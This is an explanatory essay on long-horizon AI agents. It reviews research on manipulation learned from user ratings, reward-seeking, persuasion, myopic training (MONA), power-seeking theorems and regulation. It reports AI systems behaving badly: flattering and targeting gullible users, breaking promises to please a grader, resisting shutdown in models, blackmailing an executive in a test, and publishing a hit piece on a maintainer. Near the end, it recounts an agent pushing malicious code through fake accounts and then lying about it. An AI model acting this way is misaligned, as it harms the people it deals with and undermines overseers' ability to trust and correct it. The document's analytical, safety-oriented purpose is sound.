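The advice conversations come closest to the flattery example. In the first turn, the model influences what the user does, and in the second it gets a better rating because the user enjoyed it. Williams and colleagues admit that it is unrealistic for every user to have a good experience after a harmful choice, so they reran the therapy conversations with only a few susceptible users. The background text described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and everyone else as independent. Even when just 2% were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful wishes in those users and gave the others appropriate advice. It also learned to target them when the text didn't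 say outright that they were gullible.

The remedies had mixed results. Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training did little in the therapy conversations, even when they made up 75% of the data. It improved the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity, so the scores overstated the improvement in safety. Those tests were also poor at detecting the problem, since the trained model scored the same as the original when 2% of users were susceptible.

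A second remedy, using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training, often reduced the harm. In the booking conversations, it stopped the model from falsely telling users that their bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to discourage them from travelling, for example by raising doubts about the weather. Users will eventually discover that they have no ticket, but they might never realize that the assistant raised those doubts to manipulate them.

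These results show that training on ratings can produce manipulation, but not that longer interactions make it worse, because every conversation had only one or two turns. Williams and colleagues also tried training over up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm. They blame the training method, which became unstable over so many steps, and still expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon training improves. That may be right, but their experiments neither support nor refute it.

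Another weakness is that gullible patients simulated by a language model may be caricatures. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) provides some supporting evidence from real people. After training on human approval, the models became better at convincing human evaluators that wrong answers were right, without becoming better at the tasks. The stakes were lower than in the therapy conversations, because the evaluators were judging answers to reading questions and computer code. The models also had no information about individual evaluators, so they could not target the most gullible.

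### When a model works for its grader

A model that learns to flatter in one kind of conversation may have picked up a habit that works only there. It may also have learned a more general strategy: find out what the grader rewards and provide it. The grader is the program, model or person that scores its work. Researchers call this strategy reward-seeking, and it would carry over to any new situation that has a grader.

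Behaviour alone usually doesn't show whether a model has learned to seek reward or to do what its developers want, because a grader normally rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by giving models false beliefs. The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, wrote thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader prefers one style of code and the users prefer the opposite, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If both copies follow the grader, they write code in opposite styles, and the size of the difference measures reward-seeking. The researchers used documents rather than the simpler method of describing the grader in the model's instructions,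 because models often recognise such a description as a test.

The team applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that aimed only at capability and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more. Their preferences between users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law changed comparatively little, so the training hadn't simply made them more obedient to everyone.

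In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without the tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version kept its promise mostly when it believed that honesty would score well. It had broken the promise at close to the same 87% rate before reading any documents, so the invented documents didn't teach it to break promises. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, describes the same pattern in a test where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports.

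A reward-seeking model won't necessarily try to please people. In the coding tests, when the grader and the users conflicted, o3 followed the grader. Such a model would have a reason to please a user only if it believed the user's approval counted towards its score, as with a thumbs-up button, and it might then care more about the rating than about the user. Højmark and colleagues didn't test that case, and their graders were automatic programs.

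The effect may also depend on how a developer trains its models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not replicate. This was one person's course project on a model with a different training history, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it makes assuming that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seeking risky.

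Variety in the training tasks is one possible explanation. Suppose training consists of 1,000 rounds. If every round uses the same task, a trick that works only on that task gets 1,000 rounds of practice, as many as the general strategy of working out what the grader rewards. If the rounds are spread evenly over 100 tasks, a trick that works on only one of them gets ten rounds, while the general strategy still gets 1,000. The toy model in *Physics of RL* leads to the same hypothesis. The rarer reward-seeking is before training, the more varied the training has to be for it to take over, and this threshold is roughly a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes.

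Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, replaces such arguments with a measurable quantity. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and they checked it on several models and training methods. If varied training does favour reward-seeking, a developer can't prevent it just by keeping conversations short. A model might learn to seek reward from thousands of brief coding tasks and later do so in a months-long relationship.

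### How far conversation moves real people

How much this matters depends on whether agents can change people. The largest test so far is Hackenburg and colleagues' *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), with 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants discussed an issue with a model that tried to persuade them, then rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale. The average conversation moved opinions by about nine points compared with a control group. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move them by about 16 points.

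Models became up to 51% more persuasive when trained specifically to persuade, and up to 27% more when given better instructions. Using larger models or tailoring arguments to the individual made less difference. In one training method, a second model predicted which of several replies would change the person's mind most, and the system sent that one. Cicero chose among its messages in a similar way, but it predicted moves on a board.

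Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 factual claims and found that the methods that made a model more persuasive also made it less accurate. The models persuaded mainly by packing in information, and as they made more claims, a larger share of them were false. Rewarding a system for changing people's minds does not discourage false claims unless people notice the errors.

Persuasion can also be accurate. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had 2,190 Americans talk with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in it fell by about 20% on average. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated all but one true. The evidence supported the model's position, though, while the persuaders in the political experiments often had to argue for positions where the evidence was mixed.

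*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI now beats skilled people at persuasion in written conversation, too.

Whether the effects last matters most for an agent that works over long periods, because it benefits from changing somebody only if the change survives until the next reward. A month after the political experiments, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained. The drop in conspiracy beliefs showed no sign of fading after two months. Even partial persistence could be enough to favor manipulation. If only 40% of the extra approval from flattery survived in the speech example, each later turn would earn 0.72 instead of 0.9, and ten turns of flattery would still earn more than ten turns of honesty (7.0 versus 6.0).

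That calculation applies a number about political opinions to a liking for praise, which may fade faster or slower. The participants had also agreed to a single short conversation in a study, and they had nothing to lose by telling a researcher that their opinion had changed. These trials are strong evidence that AI can shift what people say they believe, sometimes for weeks, but they don't show what an agent would do to one person over months if its reward depended on that person's behaviour.

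### Training one step at a time

The flattering assistant had an incentive to change the organiser because later ratings counted towards its reward for the first reply. One remedy is to stop counting them. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to train an agent only on the reward for its current step, while an overseer adds points for how useful the step looks for the future. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In training, the agent learns to choose the action a that maximises

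r(a) + A(a)

where r is the immediate reward and A is the overseer's approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning would instead add up r and all the rewards that follow.

Suppose an overseer reads the assistant's first reply to the organiser. An honest comment gets a rating of 0.6, and the overseer adds 0.3 because the comment should improve the speech, for a total of 0.9. Flattery gets 0.5, and the overseer adds nothing. Honesty therefore scores higher, and the total excludes the 0.9 that flattery would bring in later turns. This works even if the overseer doesn't realise that flattery changes people, as long as the overseer sees no benefit in it.

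This works only if the approval is a prediction. If the overseer let the conversation run and then added the ratings that followed, flattery would score 0.5 + 8.1 = 8.6 and honesty would score 0.6 + 5.4 = 6.0, the same as in ordinary training.

Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested MONA in three settings. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. The reward for the tests depended only on whether they were valid and correct. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that its code could easily pass. With MONA, the model scored lower in training, but its code did better on high-quality tests it had never seen.

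In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text alone. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in its tone. It described the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one, then based its decision on that tone. With MONA, it did about as well as is possible without information about nationality.

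The third setting was a small grid on which an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the game after one box. Agents that looked far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both into the hole. A one-step agent with a good overseer pushed in a single box, as the designers intended. When the researchers made the overseer's judgements less accurate, the agent had to look further ahead to solve the task, but even with a lot of error they could find a horizon that avoided the cheating.

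Farquhar and colleagues also tried approval that depended on outcomes. In the loan task, instead of using the overseer's judgement, they passed the rewritten application to a fixed copy of the decision-maker and used the result as the approval. The model went back to hiding nationality in its tone.

### What the remedy costs and what it misses

MONA keeps an agent from learning strategies that the overseer doesn't understand, including good ones. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of move 37 in the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought the move was a mistake and later considered it brilliant. An overseer would probably have given it low approval, so an agent trained with MONA would have been unlikely to learn it. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, both for this reason and because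 developers could still find and fix most cheating in other ways.

When the reward itself is faulty, MONA may sacrifice less performance than it seems to. In the programming test, ordinary training got a higher score on the measure the developers could see but produced worse code. How much performance MONA sacrifices in practice depends on how often a strange-looking plan is brilliant rather than a trick.

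MONA also does nothing to prevent manipulation that is rewarded immediately. If the reward is the user's own rating, a model that agrees with an extreme political opinion gets its thumbs up on the same turn. Farquhar and colleagues say their method can't fix this kind of sycophancy. Half of Williams and colleagues' settings, therapy and politics, had just one turn, so MONA would have made no difference there. It might have helped in the advice conversations, where the model influenced the user first and received the rating later. But none of Farquhar and colleagues' three settings included a user to influence, and the two with language models had only two steps.

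An agent can also manipulate its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but it still has an incentive to control the approval it gets now. It might tell the overseer that a bad email to the caterer is a clever long-term investment. They expect a developer to catch this more easily than a plan spread over many steps, provided each step is small enough for the overseer to judge.

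Richard Ngo's *Arguments against Myopic Training* (2020) raises a different doubt, that an agent trained one step at a time may still learn to pursue goals over many steps, just as a language model trained to predict the next word can write a coherent essay. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning creates. A model that has acquired a lasting aim in some other way, such as from a character its developers gave it, may still plan ahead. A company could also bring back the incentive by choosing between MONA-trained versions according to their ratings over a month, as in the example of the speech assistants.

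The main obstacle for the event agent would be finding an overseer to judge its emails. It may send hundreds over three months, and the overseer would need to estimate how each type affects the caterer, the venue and the organiser. Most of this judging could happen in training, with simulated caterers, and another AI could do it. The agent would then learn to write emails that the judging AI predicts will work out well, including any that flatter or mislead the caterer in ways the judging AI does not detect.

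## Why might a longer planning horizon make an agent more dangerous?

MONA removes an agent's training incentive to give up reward now for more reward later. Flattery is a fairly mild result of that incentive. Some researchers fear much worse, arguing that an agent that plans far ahead will tend to gather money and influence and resist shutdown, whatever its goal is.

The argument has four premises:

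1. Money, access, allies and freedom from interference help with a great many goals.
2. They usually cost something now and pay off later.
3. An agent that gives later consequences more weight therefore has more reason to seek them.
4. An agent that talks well can get them from people, by asking, trading or deceiving.

If all four are true, an agent that plans far ahead has a reason to gain power that nobody meant it to have, and it can use conversation to gain that power.

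Suppose the event agent needs the organiser's approval for every payment. It could spend three hours persuading the organiser to give it full access to the bank account, which would save it ten minutes on each later booking. It would recover the three hours after 18 bookings. An agent planning for only the next five bookings wouldn't do this, but one planning for the next hundred would, whatever kind of event it was booking.

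Bank access is an instrumental goal here, because the agent seeks it only to serve another goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) credits Omohundro and Bostrom as the main advocates of the idea that some instrumental goals are "convergent", meaning useful for a very wide range of final goals. Survival, money, information and open options all count as power, because each helps an agent achieve its goals, whatever they are.

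### A choice between shutdown and more options

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized the argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. A small example illustrates their result. Suppose the reading is over, and the event agent can either accept shutdown or keep its accounts. If it keeps them, it can leave them idle or use them to run one of two businesses.

```
The reading is over
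├── accept shutdown ............ 6 points a week, for good
└── keep the accounts .......... 2 points a week while idle
    ├── run a reading series ... 5 points a week, for good
    └── run a booking agency ... 9 points a week, for good
```

The points are the agent's reward. Mathematically, a reward function can assign any number to any state, so it can give points for shutdown.

To compare the branches, multiply each discounted total by 1 − γ, which turns it into a weekly average. Shutdown is worth 6. Keeping the accounts for a week and then running the agency is worth

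2(1 − γ) + 9γ = 2 + 7γ

At γ = 0.5 this comes to 5.5, so the agent accepts shutdown. At γ = 0.9 it comes to 8.3, so the agent keeps its accounts. The agent's choice switches at γ = 4/7, or about 0.57.

A single set of rewards could have been chosen to give this result, so Turner and colleagues ask what happens when the same rewards are shuffled among the states. Four different rewards can be assigned to four states in 24 ways.

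| Discount factor γ | Arrangements in which keeping the accounts is best |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 12 of 24 |
| 0.5 | 16 of 24 |
| 0.9 | 18 of 24 |

A very short-sighted agent compares only next week's points, so neither branch has an advantage. When γ is near 1, the idle week hardly matters and the agent goes wherever the 9 is. Shutdown is one of four places where the agent can stay for good, so it has the 9 in a quarter of the arrangements. If there were 999 other such places, shutdown would be best in one arrangement in 1,000.

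Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if one branch offers a copy of everything the other offers and something more, at least as many arrangements favour the larger branch as the smaller one, for any value of γ. When γ is 1, they can show for a much wider range of environments that most reward functions lead the agent away from shutdown. Their example is the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts kill the player. Most reward functions favour staying alive, although few of them resemble the game's real score.

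They also define the power of a state s as the average reward an agent could get from there if it might have any of a range of goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get starting from s under a given reward function, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and E averages over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves only the reward the agent can still influence, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of such a number. Keeping the accounts has a power of 3/4, the average when the agent can choose the highest of three such numbers.

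### What the theorem leaves out

The proof covers optimal policies, which always take the best action for their reward, in environments with a finite number of states. Turner and colleagues note that even superhuman trained agents are rarely optimal, and that in most real tasks an agent can observe only part of the situation. The event agent, for example, can't see what the caterer would accept.

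The count also gives every arrangement of rewards the same weight, but developers usually try to choose good rewards rather than picking them at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this but think it may still be hard to find a reward that doesn't favour harmful power-seeking.

The theorem also doesn't show that power-seeking agents would hurt anyone. Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is near 1, optimal agents tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others, but they say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power means taking it from someone else.

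Later work removed the requirement that the agent be optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result to any system whose choices somebody can redirect by changing a setting, such as its goal. This includes every system that chooses by the expected value of outcomes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies the theory to trained systems, but only insofar as they optimise the reward they were trained on. Evidence that they do is mixed. OpenAI's o3 followed its grader more as training went on, but a similar test on Olmo 3 did not show the effect.

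In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects to counting states as a way to predict how agents will behave. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with ten harmless ones, in each of which the agent counts a different flock of sheep. The agent can now stay for good in any of 13 states, ten of them harmless, so a far-sighted agent chooses to count sheep in ten of every 13 arrangements. If real agents behaved this way, designers would have an easy solution to the problem. If they wouldn't, because they would value all the flocks about equally, then counting states reveals little about how real agents behave, including how they respond to shutdown.

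This is a convincing objection to treating the count as a probability. It doesn't affect the calculation for a single set of rewards, in which the agent gave up its accounts at γ = 0.5 and kept them at γ = 0.9. But whether a real agent faces such a choice depends on its goals, which can't be inferred from the theorem.

Tarsney defends a weaker version of the first premise. Power is useful for most goals, but in many situations nobody can tell which option gives an agent more of it without knowing the agent's goals. For the event agent, either the caterer's loyalty or the organiser's bank login could be more useful, depending on what it is trying to achieve. The prediction is stronger when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because almost any goal would then favour taking it. The argument is therefore weaker for everyday choices like the event agent's than for systems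 far more capable than any that people can observe in such a position today.

### From an incentive to a plan

An optimal agent in Turner and colleagues' model already knows where each action leads, but a real agent has to work out that money or access would help. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes two abilities this requires. Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Strategic awareness means having a model good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people.

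As a rough test of strategic awareness, Carlsmith asks whether a system could predict, about as well as a person, what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off. The system must also use such predictions when it plans. AlphaGo fails because its model of the world covers only the Go board. Cicero fails too, because its planner represented only armies, fleets and players' orders. A language model can discuss its own shutdown in detail, but this doesn't show that it takes shutdown into account when it plans someone's event.

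An agent may also find it useful to control a resource even when nobody rewards it for doing so. Carlsmith's example is an OpenAI experiment in which two teams played hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders' reward depended only on staying out of sight, yet they learned to lock the blocks and ramps in place so that the seekers couldn't use them. The world was very simple, and it isn't clear that the agents were planning.

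Carlsmith considers long-term objectives the most dangerous kind. They leave more time to gain power and use it, and they can justify a temporary sacrifice, such as behaving well until people release the system. An agent with short-term objectives has less to gain from seeking power or making such a sacrifice, though a very capable one could do great harm quickly. Carlsmith doubts that developers will stick to short-sighted agents, because people will want to automate long-term work, such as running factories and companies.

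Plenty of people plan ahead without trying to take over anything, but Carlsmith replies that this depends on how easy power is to get. Most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque, though few devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company. Conversation can make power easier to get. For example, a visitor to the San Francisco agents' chat offered to telephone a venue for them. That was harmless, and the visitor knew what the call was for, but an agent seeking a bank login could get it the same way if it found one person willing to help.

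Thorstad points out that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Picking up the cheque harms nobody, so people's willingness to do it is little evidence that they would harm someone for the same amount. The argument for catastrophe depends on agents being willing to seek power at almost any cost to others, not just on power being useful to them.

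Carlsmith can accept much of this, since his report is concerned with agents whose objectives are already faulty. Such an agent might still have Thorstad's scruples, but it might also have been trained to avoid only the kinds of power-seeking its trainers noticed. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that penalising visible power-seeking could teach an agent to seek power discreetly, because power often helps it earn reward. In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%. These are personal estimates that multiply several uncertain judgements, so they reflect how seriously Carlsmith takes the argument and don't measure its strength.

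### Harm that builds up slowly

An agent with a long horizon could also do damage without resisting anybody's control. Chan and colleagues are concerned about delayed, systemic harms, which spread through society and appear long after the decisions that cause them, each of which can look unimportant. They cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States.

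A longer horizon can make this kind of harm more likely. Suppose that most venues in a city use the same booking agent. Raising prices by 1% loses a few bookings this month, so an agent that plans one month ahead keeps prices the same. An agent that plans five years ahead may find that customers get used to the new price and have nowhere cheaper to go. If it raises prices by 1% every quarter for five years, they end up 22% higher. Each increase is too small to alarm anyone, and the agent has done what the venues asked.

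People can also lose power without any agent setting out to take it, which Chan and colleagues call collective disempowerment. A company might hand its purchasing, then its hiring, then its budget to an agent because its competitors have done so. Each step saves money and poses too little risk to society for the company to worry about. Eventually, people may find it hard to reverse the process or understand the agent's decisions. Explaining one decision isn't enough when it is part of a plan that runs for years, and Chan and colleagues argue that people can't govern themselves without knowing why decisions are made.

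Power might also become more concentrated among people. The companies that build and run the most capable agents would gain influence over any work that others delegate to those agents. This danger would remain even if every agent obeyed its principal perfectly. Predicting these slower harms requires less speculative assumptions than predicting a takeover, but it is harder to show that agents caused them, because rents and budgets change for many other reasons.

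### Long tasks without lasting goals

The argument depends on the agent giving weight to distant consequences, and success at long tasks doesn't prove that it does. Carlsmith also notes that a system can plan when it has a task yet have no objectives between tasks.

A goal with an end date limits the incentive to gain power but may not remove it. Suppose the event agent counts only the points it earns before a deadline and doesn't discount them. If the deadline is two weeks away, shutdown earns 12 points and keeping the accounts earns 2 + 9 = 11, so the agent accepts shutdown. If the deadline is three weeks away, shutdown earns 18 and keeping the accounts earns 2 + 9 + 9 = 20, so it keeps the accounts. Deadlines are therefore a useful precaution only if they are short compared with the time the agent needs to profit from extra power.

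Whether training on long tasks produces lasting goals is an empirical question. Carlsmith expects reinforcement learning over many steps to produce far-sighted agents by default, although a short horizon may be easier for developers to check than most other properties of a goal. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which more reinforcement learning made a language model more likely to say that it wanted wealth or wanted to persuade its operator not to shut it off. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* cites another in which, among language models playing games, those fine-tuned for a high score took the most power-seeking actions. Both results suggest that training for reward can encourage power-seeking, but neither isolates the effect of a longer planning horizon.

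Chan and colleagues warn that saying one wants power is different from pursuing it, and reassuring answers call for the same caution. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The refusal shows that a language model needn't interpret instructions as literally as older thought experiments assumed, but it is weak evidence of how an agent would behave over months of work with real money.

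### When foresight favours honesty

An agent that looks further ahead also has more to lose from a bad reputation. The earlier example of the kitchen promise assumed that the caterer always finds out when the agent breaks its word. Suppose instead that the caterer finds out with probability d. Breaking the promise gains the agent g at once, and if the caterer finds out, the agent loses c in every later round. Keeping the promise pays if

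g < d · c · γ/(1 − γ)

The fraction is the sum of the later weights, γ + γ² + γ³ + …. With g = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 9 if the caterer is certain to find out, so the agent does better by keeping its promise. If the caterer has only a 20% chance of finding out, the right-hand side is 1.8, and the agent does better by breaking it.

| Discount factor γ | Chance of detection needed for honesty to pay (g = 5, c = 1) |
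|---|---|
| 0.8 | Even certain detection isn't enough |
| 0.9 | More than 56% |
| 0.99 | More than 5% |

In this example, foresight clearly helps. At γ = 0.99, a small chance of discovery is enough to keep the agent honest.

The result changes if the lie brings a lasting benefit, as power does. Suppose that breaking the promise also gains the agent b in every later round, perhaps because a false claim got it permanent access to the organiser's bank account. Honesty now pays only if

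g + b · γ/(1 − γ) < d · c · γ/(1 − γ)

If the lie brings a lasting benefit b of 0.5 a round and has a 20% chance of detection, the agent expects to lose only 0.2 a round. Its net gain from lying is 7.7 at a discount factor γ of 0.9 and 34.7 at γ = 0.99, so a longer horizon makes the lie more attractive. If detection is certain, the agent gains 0.5 a round but loses 1, and honesty is clearly the better choice at γ = 0.99. As γ approaches 1, the immediate gain g matters less, and the choice depends on whether b exceeds the expected lasting loss, d · c.

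When a lie can bring lasting power, the chance of detection therefore matters more than the planning horizon. Carlsmith makes a similar point with the example of Bob, a contractor who wants money. His employer pays him for his work, doesn't give him access to the company's bank account and relies on the law to discourage theft. These arrangements work less well if Bob is very good at hacking or at avoiding detection.

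People may not be good at catching lies by themselves, and the Diplomacy players who faced Cicero missed most of the lies they told each other. A broken promise in Diplomacy often shows on the board a turn later, but a caterer may never learn that a rival's quote was invented. Recording and checking what an agent does would raise d, and spending limits would reduce what it could gain. Both would help even if nobody knew how far ahead the agent was planning.

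### Should anyone be allowed to build such agents?

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that sufficiently capable long-term planning agents have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, and that tests are unlikely to reveal this. They propose banning the development of such agents, strictly controlling the resources needed to build them, and introducing mandatory reporting.

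The promise-keeping condition shows why a test might fail. Suppose an agent could gain 5 by misbehaving during a test, but if the testers noticed, it would lose the chance of release, which is worth 1 in every later round. At γ = 0.9, the agent behaves well if it expects them to notice. An agent that cares about honesty also behaves well, so testers can't tell the two apart. Testers can try to disguise a test as ordinary work, but Claude Fable 5.2 recognized Vending-Bench 2 as a test.

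The main difficulty with the ban is deciding which systems it covers. An inspector can't look up a language model's planning horizon, and a regulator who went by task length instead might ban a harmless programming tool and miss a persuasive agent with a long-term aim. Cohen and colleagues could reply that regulators can at least count computing resources. If tests can't show that an agent is safe, there is also reason to set the limit early because we don't know exactly where the danger starts.

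The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) treats long-horizon planning as a potential source of systemic risk. Under the code, developers should consider this capability when they assess their most advanced models, though they can still build models that have it. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's obligations for these models were already in force when Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) was published that September.

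The code's safety chapter sets out how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models, according to an explainer from Georgetown University's CSET. Cohen and colleagues' criticism applies much more to the testing than to the securing, because a limit on what an agent can spend doesn't depend on discovering its intentions. The code's supporters can also argue that it lets people keep useful agents while evidence accumulates. That is reasonable if failures come early and are small enough to correct, but not if the first clear evidence is an agent that nobody can stop.

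The safety chapter also relies on an indirect measure of danger. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). A better scaffold can let the same model act for longer without changing that number. *Position* (2025), a paper on regulating AI agents, proposes instead using the sequences of actions an agent can take autonomously. That measure is closer to the worry about agents, though a single email that commits an organiser to a ruinous contract can do more harm than a long sequence of routine actions.

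As a compromise, Chan and colleagues suggest that society could set a threshold of agency and keep systems above it out of fields such as energy, finance, health care and the military. The event agent could then plan any distance ahead, but a similar system couldn't run a power grid. Regulators would still need a way to measure agency, but a mistake would do less harm than under a complete ban, because developers could still use the system elsewhere.

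Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set more by how quickly people and organisations change than by AI's capabilities. A drug that AI discovers in a day, for example, still has to go through years of clinical trials. Banks, courts and employers could similarly slow an agent's attempts to gain power, since they check identities, require signatures and can reverse many decisions. Kapoor and colleagues call for serious reforms to these institutions. They also call for more resilience, meaning the ability to limit damage and recover when something goes wrong, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI risks.

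Someone who favours a ban could answer that institutions consist of people, and an agent that negotiates well can persuade them to make exceptions. People may also gradually give up control within institutions, as Chan and colleagues fear. A bank that replaces its loan officers with agents to keep up with competitors is no longer a human check on other agents. The expected slowness of institutions therefore offers less protection where they adopt agents quickly.

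Kapoor and colleagues' best reply is that a ban can fail too. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so society needs defences that still work when somebody builds a dangerous agent anyway. A spending limit at the organiser's bank would work whether the agent planned three months or thirty years ahead, as long as it couldn't persuade anyone at the bank to lift the limit.

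## What have agents done to people in tests and in use?

In theory, a capable agent that needs money may have a reason to get around a bank employee who refuses to lift a spending limit. Since 2025, researchers and the people affected have documented agents that blackmailed, publicly attacked or deceived someone who stood in the way of a goal.

### Blackmail at an invented company

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic tested 16 models as email assistants at a fictional company. In the main version, each model was assigned the goal of promoting American industrial competitiveness. The model learned from the company's emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it that afternoon with a system that had a different goal. Nobody suggested using this information, but Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to reveal the affair in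 96% of runs. GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

Lynch and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4 consider whether the scenario was real before it acted. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded the situation was real and 6.5% of those in which it concluded it was being tested. This difference is a correlation, because the researchers sorted runs by what the model wrote and didn't control what it concluded. The result still counts against the idea that the models were playing along with an obvious fiction.

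Critics called the scenario contrived, and Lynch and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They had deliberately closed off the harmless options and placed the emails about the affair and the replacement so close together that they almost suggested blackmail. A real office assistant could usually appeal to somebody else, and its inbox would contain thousands of irrelevant messages. The 96% blackmail rate therefore shows what a model may do when it has no harmless options, but it is almost no evidence of how often office assistants will blackmail people.

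Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had blackmailed anyone in this test. Better training may explain this, but the scenario had become famous by then, and a model that recognises a test may behave well for that reason alone.

### A rejected contribution

In February 2026, outside any test, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a change meant to speed up Matplotlib, a free program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteer maintainers who decide which outside changes to accept, turned it down because the project had set that task aside for human beginners.

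The agent looked through Shambaugh's past contributions and published a blog post accusing the maintainer of prejudice and insecurity. It later posted an apology. Shambaugh describes the episode in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and denied ordering or reviewing the post. But the operator had given the agent a written persona description that included advice not to back down when it was right.

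Outsiders can't verify the operator's account, and one incident doesn't show how often this happens. The case does show that an agent can put pressure on somebody without knowing a secret about them. It can assemble a damaging story from public records in minutes, and the target may have to deal with the results for much longer.

### Fake supporters for malicious code

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, recorded a more sustained attempt to manipulate a maintainer in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. AISI gave them access to the real internet so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It wasn't studying how agents treat people, and it did not specifically tell them to avoid manipulating anyone.

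Deutscher's *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project* (2026) recounts that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods. When those failed, it noticed that a machine in the simulated network sometimes contacted GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It planned to get malicious code accepted into a project there so that the machine would download it. The project it chose belonged to a real developer who had nothing to do with the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) adds that Mythos 5 had not adequately checked whether the project was connected to the network.

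Mythos 5 researched the project's maintainers, submitted the code from a fake account and emailed the developer to urge approval. An outside developer examined the code and warned that it was malicious. Mythos 5 called the problem an "honest mistake" and claimed to have fixed it while trying to add the malicious code again. It used a second account to argue for the change, edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer never accepted the code. Mythos 5 was still pressing for approval when it reached its token limit and the run ended.

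Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls this conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". UK AISI found no resulting harm, but noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

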